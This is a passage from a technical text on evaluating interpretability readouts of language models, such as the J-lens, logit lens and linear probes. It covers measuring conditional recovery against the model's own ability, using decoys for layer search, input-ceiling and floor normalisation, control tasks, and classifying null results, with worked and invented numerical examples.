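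The area keeps information that a single cut-off loses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that Minerva-7B suppresses and counted an answer as found if it ranked in the top 10. On four prompts, the answer ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so pass@10 gives the J-lens four successes and the logit lens four failures. With $K = 1000$, the area on these prompts is about 0.7 for the J-lens and 0.56 to 0.59 for the logit lens, so the J-lens is still better, but the gap is much smaller than under pass@10.

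The formula works for any rank, including the target's rank in the model's output. The model scores 0.67 if it ranks the target tenth and 0.33 if the target is hundredth. This puts the model's ceiling on the same scale as the lens score. A lens area of 0.40 is good if the model's own area is 0.45 and poor if the model's area is 0.95.

When the target is the model's next word, getting the output rank takes no extra work, because the function in *jacobian-lens* that applies the lens also returns the model's own scores. For intermediates, getting the output rank requires asking the model a separate question about each one.

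### Three ways to combine the two ranks

Once every item has a readout rank and an output rank, a researcher can compare them in at least three ways. Conditional recovery uses a cut-off for each and asks how often the readout succeeds where the model does:

$$\text{conditional recovery} = \frac{\text{items that the model can produce and the readout recovers}}{\text{items that the model can produce}}$$

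The ratio of areas divides the readout's average area by the model's. The paired difference of log ranks is computed for each item and then averaged:

$$d_i = \ln r_i^{\text{readout}} - \ln r_i^{\text{output}}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the average difference makes it easier to interpret. A result of 3 means the readout typically ranks the target three times further down than the model does.

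Four invented items show how the results differ, with a cut-off of 10 and $K = 1000$:

| Item | Output rank | Readout rank | Output area | Readout area | Log-rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.90 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The model can produce the first three targets and the readout recovers two of them, so conditional recovery is 67%. The ratio of areas is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. The average log-rank difference is 0.97, so the readout ranks the target about 2.6 times further down than the model does.

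Conditional recovery is the easiest of the three to explain, and it measures what most people want to know. Its weakness is the cut-off, because a target at output rank 11 counts as impossible for the model and the score ignores the readout's result on it. The ratio of areas needs no cut-off, but it pools all items, so a readout's successes on targets the model doesn't know can offset its misses on targets the model does know. The ratio also becomes unstable when the model's own area is close to zero.

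The paired difference shows which items cause the gap, and here most of it comes from item 2. But the paired difference treats a drop from 400th to 800th the same as a drop from 1st to 2nd, even though neither 400th nor 800th would count as recovery. Capping all ranks at $K$ limits this problem, and the average difference then equals $\ln K$ times the gap between the two areas. For most purposes, it is enough to report conditional recovery along with the paired difference.

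### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher tests the same lens method on two models with the same 200 items. Model A can produce 120 of the targets. Its lens recovers 84 of those and 6 of the 80 that the model cannot produce. Model B can produce 160, and its lens recovers 104 of those and 8 of the 40 that the model cannot produce.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recovery | 90/200 = 45% | 112/200 = 56% |
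| Conditional recovery | 84/120 = 70% | 104/160 = 65% |
| 95% interval for conditional recovery | 61–77% | 57–72% |
| Recovery where the model can't produce the target | 6/80 = 7.5% | 8/40 = 20% |

The lens seems to work better on model B by raw recovery, and the 11-point gap is statistically significant. Conditional recovery is 5 points higher on model A, but that difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the Wilson intervals for the two models overlap heavily. The data are therefore consistent with the lens working equally well on both models.

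Conditional recovery counts only the lens's successes on targets the model can produce. Dividing the lens's total by the model's total gives 90/120 = 75% for model A, which is too high because 6 of the 90 successes are on targets the model couldn't produce. This ratio can exceed 100%, for example if a model can produce 10 targets and the lens recovers 15.

Published tables can lead readers to mistake a ratio of two scores for a conditional success rate. Wang and Reid changed an intermediate inside three models on 90 two-step prompts and counted how often the answer changed to match. This happened on 47 prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, which answered 57 correctly without any intervention. The corresponding counts were 26 and 43 for Ouro, and 5 and 25 for Huginn. Wang and Reid use the counts without intervention to warn that Huginn's low scores partly reflect its inability to do the task. But 5/25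 is a conditional success rate only if all five changed answers came from the 25 prompts that Huginn had answered correctly.

Even a correct conditional rate can mislead, because each model is judged on different items. Model B's 160 targets probably include harder ones that model A can't produce, and these may also be harder for a lens to read. Comparing the models only on items that both can produce fixes this. Suppose there are 110 such items, and the lens recovers 78 (71%) on model A and 79 (72%) on model B. Model A's lead disappears, because it came from the 50 targets that only model B could produce, of which the lens recovered just 25.

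The shared items also allow a paired test, which looks only at the targets recovered on one model but not the other. If 16 targets are recovered only on model A and 17 only on model B, there is no sign of a difference. This comparison leaves out whatever the weaker model can't do, which may be the most interesting part of the test, so it should accompany the separate conditional rates rather than replace them.

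In another experiment, Wang and Reid removed a concept from each model's internal state and scored only the prompts that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Qwen kept its answer on 26 of 36 prompts, Ouro on 30 of 42 and Huginn on 17 of 28. The models were scored on different sets of prompts, and Huginn's set is so small that the interval for its 61% rate runs from 42% to 76%.

*Legible Failures* (2026) measures how often a probe finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Under a rule fixed in advance, it reports a score only for models with enough wrong answers. Qwen2.5-14B was correct on 97.9% of trials, which left about 4 errors in a test set of 200, so it gets no score. The study also leaves such models out of the average, because counting them as probe failures would lower the average without evidence that the probe had failed.

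Conditional recovery also changes when items are put in the wrong group. Suppose a lens recovers 75% of the targets a model can produce and 5% of the others. If a tenth of the "can produce" group doesn't belong there, the measured rate is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 5% = 68%. Errors on this scale are realistic, since Faghih and colleagues found that a single wording gave the opposite of a model's usual result on more than a tenth of the questions in two benchmarks.

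### Searching many layers

If a study counts a target as recovered when the lens finds it at any layer, a lens on a 60-layer model has 60 chances to find it, while the model's output has only one. A lens that ranked 100,000 tokens at random would put a given target in its top 10 once in 10,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one such hit is 0.6% across 60 layers, and 11% if the search also covers 20 token positions.

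Picking the best layer also inflates the area. With $K = 1000$, the random lens has an expected area of about 0.001 at one layer and about 0.03 at the best of 23 layers. The poetry scores of 0.039 and 0.031 on Qwen3.5-0.8B are also from the best of 23 layers, so they may be almost entirely due to chance.

These calculations are only rough. Neighbouring layers produce similar lists, so 60 layers count as far fewer than 60 independent attempts. On the other hand, some tokens are more likely to appear than others. On a prompt about European currencies, "Italy" may rank high at some layer even if the model never identifies it.

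Decoys measure the effect directly. For each target, the researcher picks one or more words of the same type and similar frequency that the prompt doesn't call for, such as "Portugal" for "Italy". Each decoy is searched for over the same layers and positions as the target, and its best rank is recorded in the same way. If 70% of the targets reach the top 10 but 30% of the decoys do too, the 70% is much less impressive than it looks. The researcher should choose the decoys before seeing the lens results, since choosing them afterwards makes it easy to inflate the gap between the target and decoy rates.

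Wang and Reid asked three models to bring an absent concept to mind, then took the concept's best rank over a range of layers and positions. The concept reached the top five in 1–3% of cases, but matched decoys did just as well, to within 0.01, so the experiment found no signal.

Gurnee and colleagues describe no decoys in their comparison of the lenses. All three lenses had the same number of layers to search, which makes the comparison fairer, but a lens whose list changes from layer to layer still gets more distinct guesses, and so more chances to be right by luck, than one that repeats the same tokens, as the tuned lens tends to do. Their intervention results are better protected against this objection, because luck in a search over layers can't produce them. When they swapped one intermediate for another along each lens's directions, the J-lens changed the model's answer to the matching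 one substantially more often than the other lenses did, at all three model sizes.

Another option is to choose the layer on one set of items and score the lens at that layer on another. *Legible Failures* notes that picking a probe's layer by its test accuracy inflates that accuracy. A fixed layer gives the lens one attempt, like the model, but the best depth varies between items. In Ouro, Wang and Reid found "Italy" in the second pass through the network for the currency riddle, while the answer to 47 + 38 settled in the middle layers only in the fourth pass. A single layer would miss one of them. Searching all layers with decoys is therefore usually better for intermediate results, and a fixed layer is better for comparing a readout with the model's immediate answer.

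### Copying the output

A readout can also reach the ceiling without revealing anything about the steps behind the answer. If the targets are the model's own answers, a readout that predicts them perfectly will have a ratio of areas of 1. The tuned lens is trained to make this prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it was the best predictor of the model's next token at every depth, while the J-lens was the worst, behind the logit lens through most of the network. The order was reversed on intermediates.

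On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens's top token from layer 38 onwards was "red", the answer. "Mars", the intermediate, appeared in some layers but ranked lower because predictions of the output took the top places. The two sets on which the tuned lens recovered almost nothing were association and poetry. In both, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, which gives no information about the intermediate.

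In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a fixed vector that it adds for every prompt. So part of its success at predicting the output there didn't come from reading the model's state. In contrast, Wang and Reid found that a J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B agreed with the model's final choice on only 2% of tokens but still recovered "Italy" from the currency riddle. Agreement with the output is therefore the wrong score for a readout of intermediate results.

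### How often do studies report both?

Few published studies give a lens's rank for a target next to the model's own rank for it, though several come close. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the readout rank can be interpreted without the model's rank because every target has output rank 1. *JLence*, a personal reproduction on four small open models, traces the rank of "Paris" through the layers for a question about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The last layer of a lens is the model's output, so such a chart contains both ranks whenever the target is the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, while the logit lens did so only by layer 31. This result comes from a single prompt, so it is little evidence of how often the lens succeeds.

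Walters and colleagues come closest with a larger set. They ask models to name a footballer's current club after reading a web page about his transfer, and they plot the ranks of the old and new clubs at every layer, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The plots show how the lens behaves when the model succeeds and when it fails, but the paper gives no single score that relates the two.

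Studies of probes do this more often, because a probe's accuracy is easy to compare with the model's. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares three ways of getting the same verdict from a model: its written answer, the margin between its output scores, and a probe. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the written answer scored 0.500, the margin 0.887 and the probe 0.964. Using the margin as the ceiling instead of the written answer reduces the probe's lead from 0.46 to 0.08. At 4 billion parameters, the probe scored only slightly higher than the margin, 0.989 to 0.979. Anyone who compared the probe only with the written answer would have credited it with finding knowledge that was already in the model's output scores.

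### What a study should report

No standard format exists, but a reader needs the following to judge a readout against the model's ability:

- the prompt and the criterion used to decide that the model can produce a target, and, for intermediates, the separate question that tested them
- the number of items in each of the four groups formed by the model's success or failure and the readout's, which lets readers calculate every rate themselves
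- conditional recovery with an interval, next to raw recovery
- the cut-off k, the largest value $K$ if there is an area, and whether ranks start at 0 or 1
- the treatment of targets with several tokens or spellings
- the layers and positions searched, how the researcher chose them, and the score of decoys in the same search
- the training data and objective of the readout, especially if it learned to predict the model's output
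- for comparisons between models, the results on the items that all of them can produce

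## What is the most that any probe could recover from the input?

The input ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach from the text the model received, and no probe of the model's internal state can exceed it except by luck. A probe can exceed the capability ceiling, which describes what the model writes or ranks highly when asked. The product of two ten-digit numbers follows from the numbers, so its input ceiling is 100% even for a model that gets every product wrong. For the result of a future coin toss, the input ceiling is 50% for every model.

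### Why a model can't add information about the target

Call the target $T$, the prompt $X$, the model's internal state after some layer $H$, and the output $Y$. A model with fixed weights computes $H$ from $X$ and $Y$ from $H$, which gives the chain $T \to X \to H \to Y$. Information theory has a result for such chains, the data-processing inequality:

$$I(T;Y) \le I(T;H) \le I(T;X)$$

$I(T;X)$ is the mutual information between the target $T$ and the prompt $X$, or how much seeing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the target. It is measured in bits, and one bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

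Any predictor that works from the internal state $H$ can be turned into one that works from the prompt $X$ by running the model up to that layer and then applying the predictor. So the best score from $H$ can't exceed the best score from $X$, and by the same argument the best score from the output $Y$ can't exceed the best score from $H$. Sampling the output randomly doesn't help, since the randomness is unrelated to the target. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves this ordering for sampled outputs and adds a loss before $X$ for prompts that omit context relevant to the target.

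For example, suppose each prompt describes a spider, an ant, a dog or a cat, equally often, and asks how many legs the animal has. The target is the animal, which takes 2 bits to specify. A correct answer is 8, 6 or 4, and carries only 1.5 bits about the animal because dogs and cats both have 4 legs. Even if the model always answers correctly, someone who sees only the answer can name the animal at most 75% of the time, while a probe on the internal state could reach 100%. The upper bound on a probe is therefore set by the input, not by the output, which comes last in the inequality.

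$H$ must include everything the output depends on. The output at the last position draws on earlier positions through attention, so one vector from a middle layer may contain less information about the target than the output does. A single vector determines the scores for the next token only after the last layer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses the same chain to define the ratio $I(T;Y)/I(T;H)$, the share of the available information that reaches the output. In the animal example it is 0.75. The paper proposes estimating the information in the output from the model's error rate and the information in the internal state from a probe. Both estimates are lower bounds, so the estimated ratio can be too high or too low.

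### Information that a probe can use

The inequality concerns predictors with unlimited power. Encrypting a text destroys no information about its topic, but a classifier without the key can no longer find the topic. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses encryption to explain usable information, which is the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. Xu and colleagues introduced the concept in 2020. Processing can increase usable information, as when decryption makes the topic readable again.

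A language model's layers can put the answer into a form that a linear formula can read, so a linear probe may fail on the raw text and succeed at layer 20. A linear predictor's best score on the raw text is therefore a poor estimate of the input ceiling. Estimating the ceiling requires the strongest predictors available.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe can also score well just because simple features of the input reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places each probe score between two reference points. The score is usually $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a predictor accounts for. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the target's mean scores 0.

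The researcher first declares some restricted information $O$, such as the spelling of a place name, and the full information $I$ that the model receives. Then

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows $O$. The first quantity is the floor, the best $R^2$ reachable from the restricted information alone. The second is the input ceiling, and the gap between them is the headroom. Garg's normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

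$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

A $U$ of 0 means that the probe does only as well as the simple features, and a $U$ of 1 means that it recovers as much as any probe could from the input. $U$ is negative when the probe does worse than the simple features.

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The target depends on how much a gene's activity varies between cells, and the floor uses only the sequencing depth, a measure of how thoroughly each cell was read. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset, where depth alone scored 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where depth alone scored 0.13. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, so $U$ is 0.57 for the first and 0.52 for the second, which are much closer together than the raw scores.

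### When the data change

Garg's main test used small transformers (up to 794,000 parameters) trained on meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies of one effect. For each study, the model receives an estimated effect $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the uncertainty from a finite sample. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that is not in the input. The model can only infer $\tau^2$ from the scatter of the estimates.

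The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. A study with a sampling variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 10 if $\tau^2$ is 0, but only 2 if $\tau^2$ is 0.4. The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of the weights:

$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The restricted information is the list of sampling variances, and the full information adds the estimated effects. The headroom is thus the possible gain from inferring $\tau^2$. Garg could compute the floor and the ceiling exactly because he generated the data.

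He then changed the data. The new studies were smaller and noisier, and the median share of a study's total variance that came from sampling rose from 31% to 71%. The largest model gave these results:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Input ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| $U$ | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data, $U = (0.64 - 0.01)/(0.82 - 0.01) = 0.78$. On the shifted data, $U = (0.40 - 0.09)/(0.47 - 0.09) = 0.82$. Across five training runs, $U$ had a standard deviation of 0.06 on the original data and 0.08 on the shifted data, so the small rise is probably noise.

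The noisy estimates now reveal little about $\tau^2$, and even a perfect statistician with the whole input could explain only 47% of the target's variance. Garg calls this weak identification. The raw fall from 0.64 to 0.40 therefore does not by itself show that the representation breaks down on unfamiliar data. Headroom can also vanish when the hidden quantity stops mattering to the target, because the floor then rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The floor rose by only 0.08, although a large rise might have been expected because the weights depend less on $\tau^2$ when sampling variance dominates.

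The result covers one target inside the model, not the quality of the model's answers. The model's prediction error rose 12-fold from the original data to the shifted data. It was 1.03 times as large on the original data, and 2.1 times as large on the shifted data, as the error of an ideal method that knows $\tau^2$. Garg didn't compute the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$, so it is unclear how much of the increase was avoidable.

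### Conditional probing

An older method compares a probe with a baseline but uses no ceiling. Hewitt and three colleagues introduced it in 2021 as conditional probing. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline information and another on the baseline plus the internal state, and reports the gain:

$$\text{gain} = R^2_{O,H} - R^2_O$$

This is fairer than comparing separate probes on $O$ and $H$, which would penalise an internal state for discarding some of the simple information even if it had added something new.

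On the meta-analysis data, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 after the shift, and the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, both estimated with linear predictors. The ratio of gain to headroom was 0.95 both before and after. The gain alone would suggest that the representation lost about half of what it added. Without a ceiling, conditional probing can't show whether the model extracts less or the data contain less.

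Comparing the 0.95 with the earlier 0.78 shows that underestimating the ceiling inflates the normalised score $U$. The linear predictors estimate the ceiling on the original data as 0.63, but the exact value is 0.82. A linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.60 therefore gets a $U$ of 0.95 against the linear ceiling and 0.73 against the exact one. Ceiling estimates are usually too low, because a fitted predictor rarely reaches the best possible score. Underestimating the floor also inflates $U$ for any probe that scores below the ceiling.

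Belinkov lists substitutes that researchers have used for the input ceiling: human performance, the best published result, and the performance of a separate model trained to predict the target directly from the text. All of these can lie below the true ceiling.

The baseline can also be the model's own output. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) uses this baseline for models that generate human movement. Measured against the usual baselines, the layers seemed to contain physical knowledge about balance and flight that the output lacked. After Ghorbani tuned the readouts of the output as carefully as those of the layers, adding a layer improved the score by at most 0.01. The one clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, where a layer added about 0.08 early in generation.

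### Four language-model claims against a text-only floor

Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three of them, the floor is a classifier or regressor trained on fragments of the input text, such as groups of two to four letters, without any language model. He set the ceiling to 1 throughout. The table gives some of the results, as $R^2$ for places and accuracy for the rest. Pairs of values are for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

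| Target | Floor | Probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
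| A user's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

**Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places. The spelling of a name alone predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some names contain a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still do much better than spelling for places worldwide and in the United States, so the claim holds at those scales. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a number, the larger model's probe is within the margin of error of the spelling-only floor, and the smaller model's is below it.

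In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the mover's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model on lists of moves and reported that it represents the board. Garg's floor records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. A linear probe for black and white discs does worse than this floor, and a nonlinear probe recovers 45% of the headroom. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, which is good evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

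The floor also depends on which information the researcher uses to compute it. When it is based on only the move number and the square's position, the Othello floor is 0.62, and the nonlinear probe recovers 72% of the headroom instead of 45%.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a direction in the model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones. For statements that compare two numbers, a text classifier reaches 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on them shows little. Training on one kind of statement and testing on another gives better evidence. Garg checked four such transfers. In two, the text classifier was at chance, while the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. In the other two, cues learned from the training statements predicted the wrong labels on the test statements, so the text classifier fell below chance, and the probes scored from 0.07 to 0.75. The claim therefore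 held clearly in two of the four transfers.

**User demographics.** Chen and colleagues (2024) read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. A text classifier sets a floor of 92–98% on the same conversations, and each probe score is within the margin of error of its floor. Language models wrote the conversations to reveal these attributes, so a classifier can infer them from the wording. We therefore can't tell from the probe scores whether the model builds a picture of its user. $U$ is unreliable here because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, and a probe that scores about one point below the floor gets a $U$ of −0.24.

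These values of $U$ are approximate. Using a ceiling of 1 can only lower a positive $U$, and a better text classifier would lower it further by raising the floor.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A floor tests what simple features of the input predict, but a probe may also learn the task from its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one fixed tag, chosen at random from the 45 possible, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

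| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP probe is slightly more accurate but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

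Control tasks work only when the test words also occur in the training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for letter counts, omits them because all its test words are new, so memorising the training words can't help. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design a control for properties of whole sentences. Some researchers adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. To check whether its probes had simply learned which token positions tend to go with success, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among internal states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls.

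Held-out data are enough to detect simple memorisation, without a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them had the right answer in their top ten on fewer than 10% of the test items.

The main objection is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe scored 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the two scores should be about the same. One likely explanation is that the trained model makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe memorise a label for each word.

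Low selectivity can reflect a model that represents word identity well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that selectivity for two measures of sentence structure was negative throughout the model's training, because word identity was easier to read out than grammar. A probe on a model with random weights is a useful second check, since it shows how much the probe can learn when the model has learned nothing.

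### Facts that are not in the prompt

Researchers can estimate the input ceiling if the target follows from the input by a rule, as an Othello board follows from the moves. The ceiling is harder to estimate for factual knowledge. Suppose the prompt gives only a novel's title, and the target is the country where its author was born. In the sense of the data-processing inequality, the ceiling is 100%, because the title determines the author. But a predictor trained on 800 titles learns almost nothing about who wrote 200 others, so it would score close to the floor. Garg had this problem with the locations of cities and the truth of statements, and so set the ceiling to 1.

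That ceiling is safe, but it doesn't account for facts the model never learned. The model's own ability is a more useful reference here because the knowledge has to come from its weights. This step is reasoning rather than a published result, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a probe predicts the author's birth country with 0.55 accuracy, a text-only floor reaches 0.25, and the model answers correctly for 0.65 of the titles. The probe recovers $0.30/0.75 = 40\%$ of the headroom if the ceiling is 1, and $0.30/0.40 = 75\%$ if the ceiling is the model's own accuracy. The first score is lower because it includes a penalty for authors the model doesn't know. The 25% shortfall in the second score mostly reflects what the probe missed.

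If the score uses the model's ability in place of the input ceiling, it can exceed 100%, because a probe can outperform the model's output. Underestimating the model's ability also inflates the score, just as it inflates $U$. For example, if a badly chosen wording lowers the estimate to 0.55, the same probe appears to recover all of the headroom. Like the ratio of areas, this score pools all items, so a researcher should report conditional recovery next to it.

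## How can a miss be traced to the model or to the readout?

Conditional recovery measures the share of producible targets that a readout finds, but it does not explain why the readout missed a particular target. Wang and Reid offer a scheme for sorting failures by cause. They took the experiments that Gurnee and colleagues ran on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and repeated them on Qwen3.6-27B, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Several experiments showed little or no effect on some of these models, and Wang and Reid attribute these null results to capability floors, readout bounds or an instrument blind spot.

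### Three kinds of null result

The main cases are below. Figures in brackets give the model's accuracy without any intervention, where Wang and Reid report it.

| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an unwritten intermediate changes the answer | 54–70% | 52% (63%) | 29% (48%) | 6% (28%) | Capability floor, in part, for Huginn |
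| Swapping a concept named in the prompt changes the answer | 40% | 42% | 38% (66%) | 13% (44%) | Capability floor, in part, for Huginn |
| Words from a list that the lens recovers | about 25 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | Readout bound |
| A concept the model must bring to mind reaches the lens's top five | concept appears | 1% | 3% | 1% | Instrument blind spot |

A capability floor is a null result that arises because the model can't do the task. In the second experiment, the researcher replaces "France" with "China" inside the model while it reads a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes to "Beijing". This can only work if the model knows the capital of China. Huginn answered 44% of these prompts correctly without intervention, so to match Qwen's 42% swap success rate, the swap would have had to succeed on nearly every question Huginn could answer.

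The floor explains only part of the gap. Huginn's answer changed on 13% of trials, which is less than a third of its 44% accuracy, while Ouro's changed on 38%, which is more than half of its 66% accuracy.

Another experiment, in which Huginn read passages and had to name each one's author, shows a floor more clearly. The passage's language, which matters for that question, was always among the lens's top five words, versus 62% of the time when it was irrelevant. But Huginn answered none of the eight author questions correctly, so a researcher who looked only at the answers might have concluded that it hadn't represented the language.

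A readout bound is a null result that occurs because the content is present but the readout can't recover enough of it. Wang and Reid had models read lists of words in blocks of 20, told them to hold the words in mind, and counted how many words the lens could still recover at each comma. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen did worst and the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro did best. They take this to rule out the explanation that smaller models store less.

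Wang and Reid then analysed the same states with gradient pursuit. Every word in the vocabulary has a lens direction, a vector that tends to push the model towards saying that word. Gradient pursuit approximates a state as a sum of a few of these directions, adding at each step the direction that best accounts for the remainder. Counting the words in that sum raised the totals to 2.0 for Qwen, 4.9 for Ouro and 3.6 for Huginn. The limit doubled when the counting method changed, so it can't come entirely from the model. The new totals still don't measure the models' real capacity, because they don't report how many of the words each model can recite, which is the ceiling against which to judge the totals.

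The instrument blind spot covers content that the J-lens can't show even in principle. Wang and Reid's example is the experiment, described earlier, in which models had to bring an absent concept to mind. They argue that the J-lens is built only from a state's influence on the output, so it can't show content that has no current influence. An empty lens could then mean that the model doesn't hold the concept, or that it holds the concept without using it.

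### The boot-shaped country

One riddle asked for the currency of the boot-shaped country before 2002. Ouro answered "the Italian lira" and Huginn answered the euro. To compare the two models' states, Wang and Reid used gradient pursuit with up to 25 directions per state and counted the slots (combinations of layer and position) where a word made a substantial contribution.

Ouro's count for "Italy" rose with each pass, from 177 to 390. The count for "euro", which the date and the word "currency" both suggest, peaked at 259 in the second pass and then fell to 188. In Huginn, "Italy", "Italian" and words for the lira together occupied 5 slots across all 67 layers, and never more than 9 under any of the twelve settings Wang and Reid tried. They conclude that the country never entered the part of Huginn's state that the lens describes.

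The counts are consistent with the answers, so the difference probably lies in the models, but this isn't proof. Each model has its own lens, and Huginn's may be worse at detecting Italy. Even with 50 directions, gradient pursuit explains only 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's state and 10.2% in Huginn's, so Italy could be in the unexplained part. The counts also include positions in the reply, so some of Ouro's slots may come after it had started to write "Italian".

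Asking Huginn for the country alone, as suggested earlier, would help identify the cause of the miss. If Huginn can't answer, there was no answer for the lens to show, and the miss is a capability floor. If Huginn answers "Italy" and the lens shows "Italy" as it does so, then Huginn can recall the fact and the lens can display it. The near absence of "Italy" from the lens output on the riddle would then suggest that Huginn didn't use the fact there. If Huginn answers "Italy" but the lens doesn't show it until the last layers, the lens is the most likely cause.

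Wang and Reid report no such question, but they did give Huginn the riddle as the unfinished sentence quoted earlier. The expected words appeared in the lens weakly and in late repetitions. Huginn may therefore link the boot to Italy, but too weakly or too slowly for the link to decide the answer.

### A lens aimed at the wrong state

The J-lens aimed at Ouro's final state clearly failed as a readout, returning punctuation even for passes with meaningful content. This happened because Ouro's developers trained the state at the end of every pass so that the output layer could turn it directly into a next-token prediction. Each pass therefore converts its results into something close to a prediction, and the next pass rebuilds its working content from that.

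A J-lens is a fixed linear map, so it can't follow a concept through this conversion. Wang and Reid mapped states from the middle of the second pass to the middle of the third, both of which contained Italy. The mapped state kept 27–46% of its overall magnitude, but its Italy component was only about a tenth of that in the actual third-pass state, and the map no longer distinguished Italy from control words.

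General measures of accuracy didn't reveal the problem. The map across Ouro's passes did not preserve Italy, even though the states it produced had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 to the real ones (1 would be a perfect match in direction), while a map across 39 layers of Qwen reached only 0.19 and did preserve it. Agreement with later layers, like agreement with the output, is therefore a poor test of whether a lens can recover a given target. Researchers have to test the lens on a target known to be present.

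In Huginn, each lens works only for states one or two repetitions before its target state. On the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", a lens aimed at the fourth repetition ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, and a lens aimed at the eighth did so at repetition 7. With four lenses spread over the network, 32 layers appeared completely empty on a prompt about the largest land animal. After Wang and Reid fitted twelve more, so that every layer had a target within one repetition, no layer appeared empty. The original four had also made content seem to build up with depth, but this trend mostly disappeared with the full set.

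Yan and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the decline with distance. Let $h$ be a state at some layer and $y$ the average of the final states at that position and later ones. The linear map that best predicts $y$ from $h$ is

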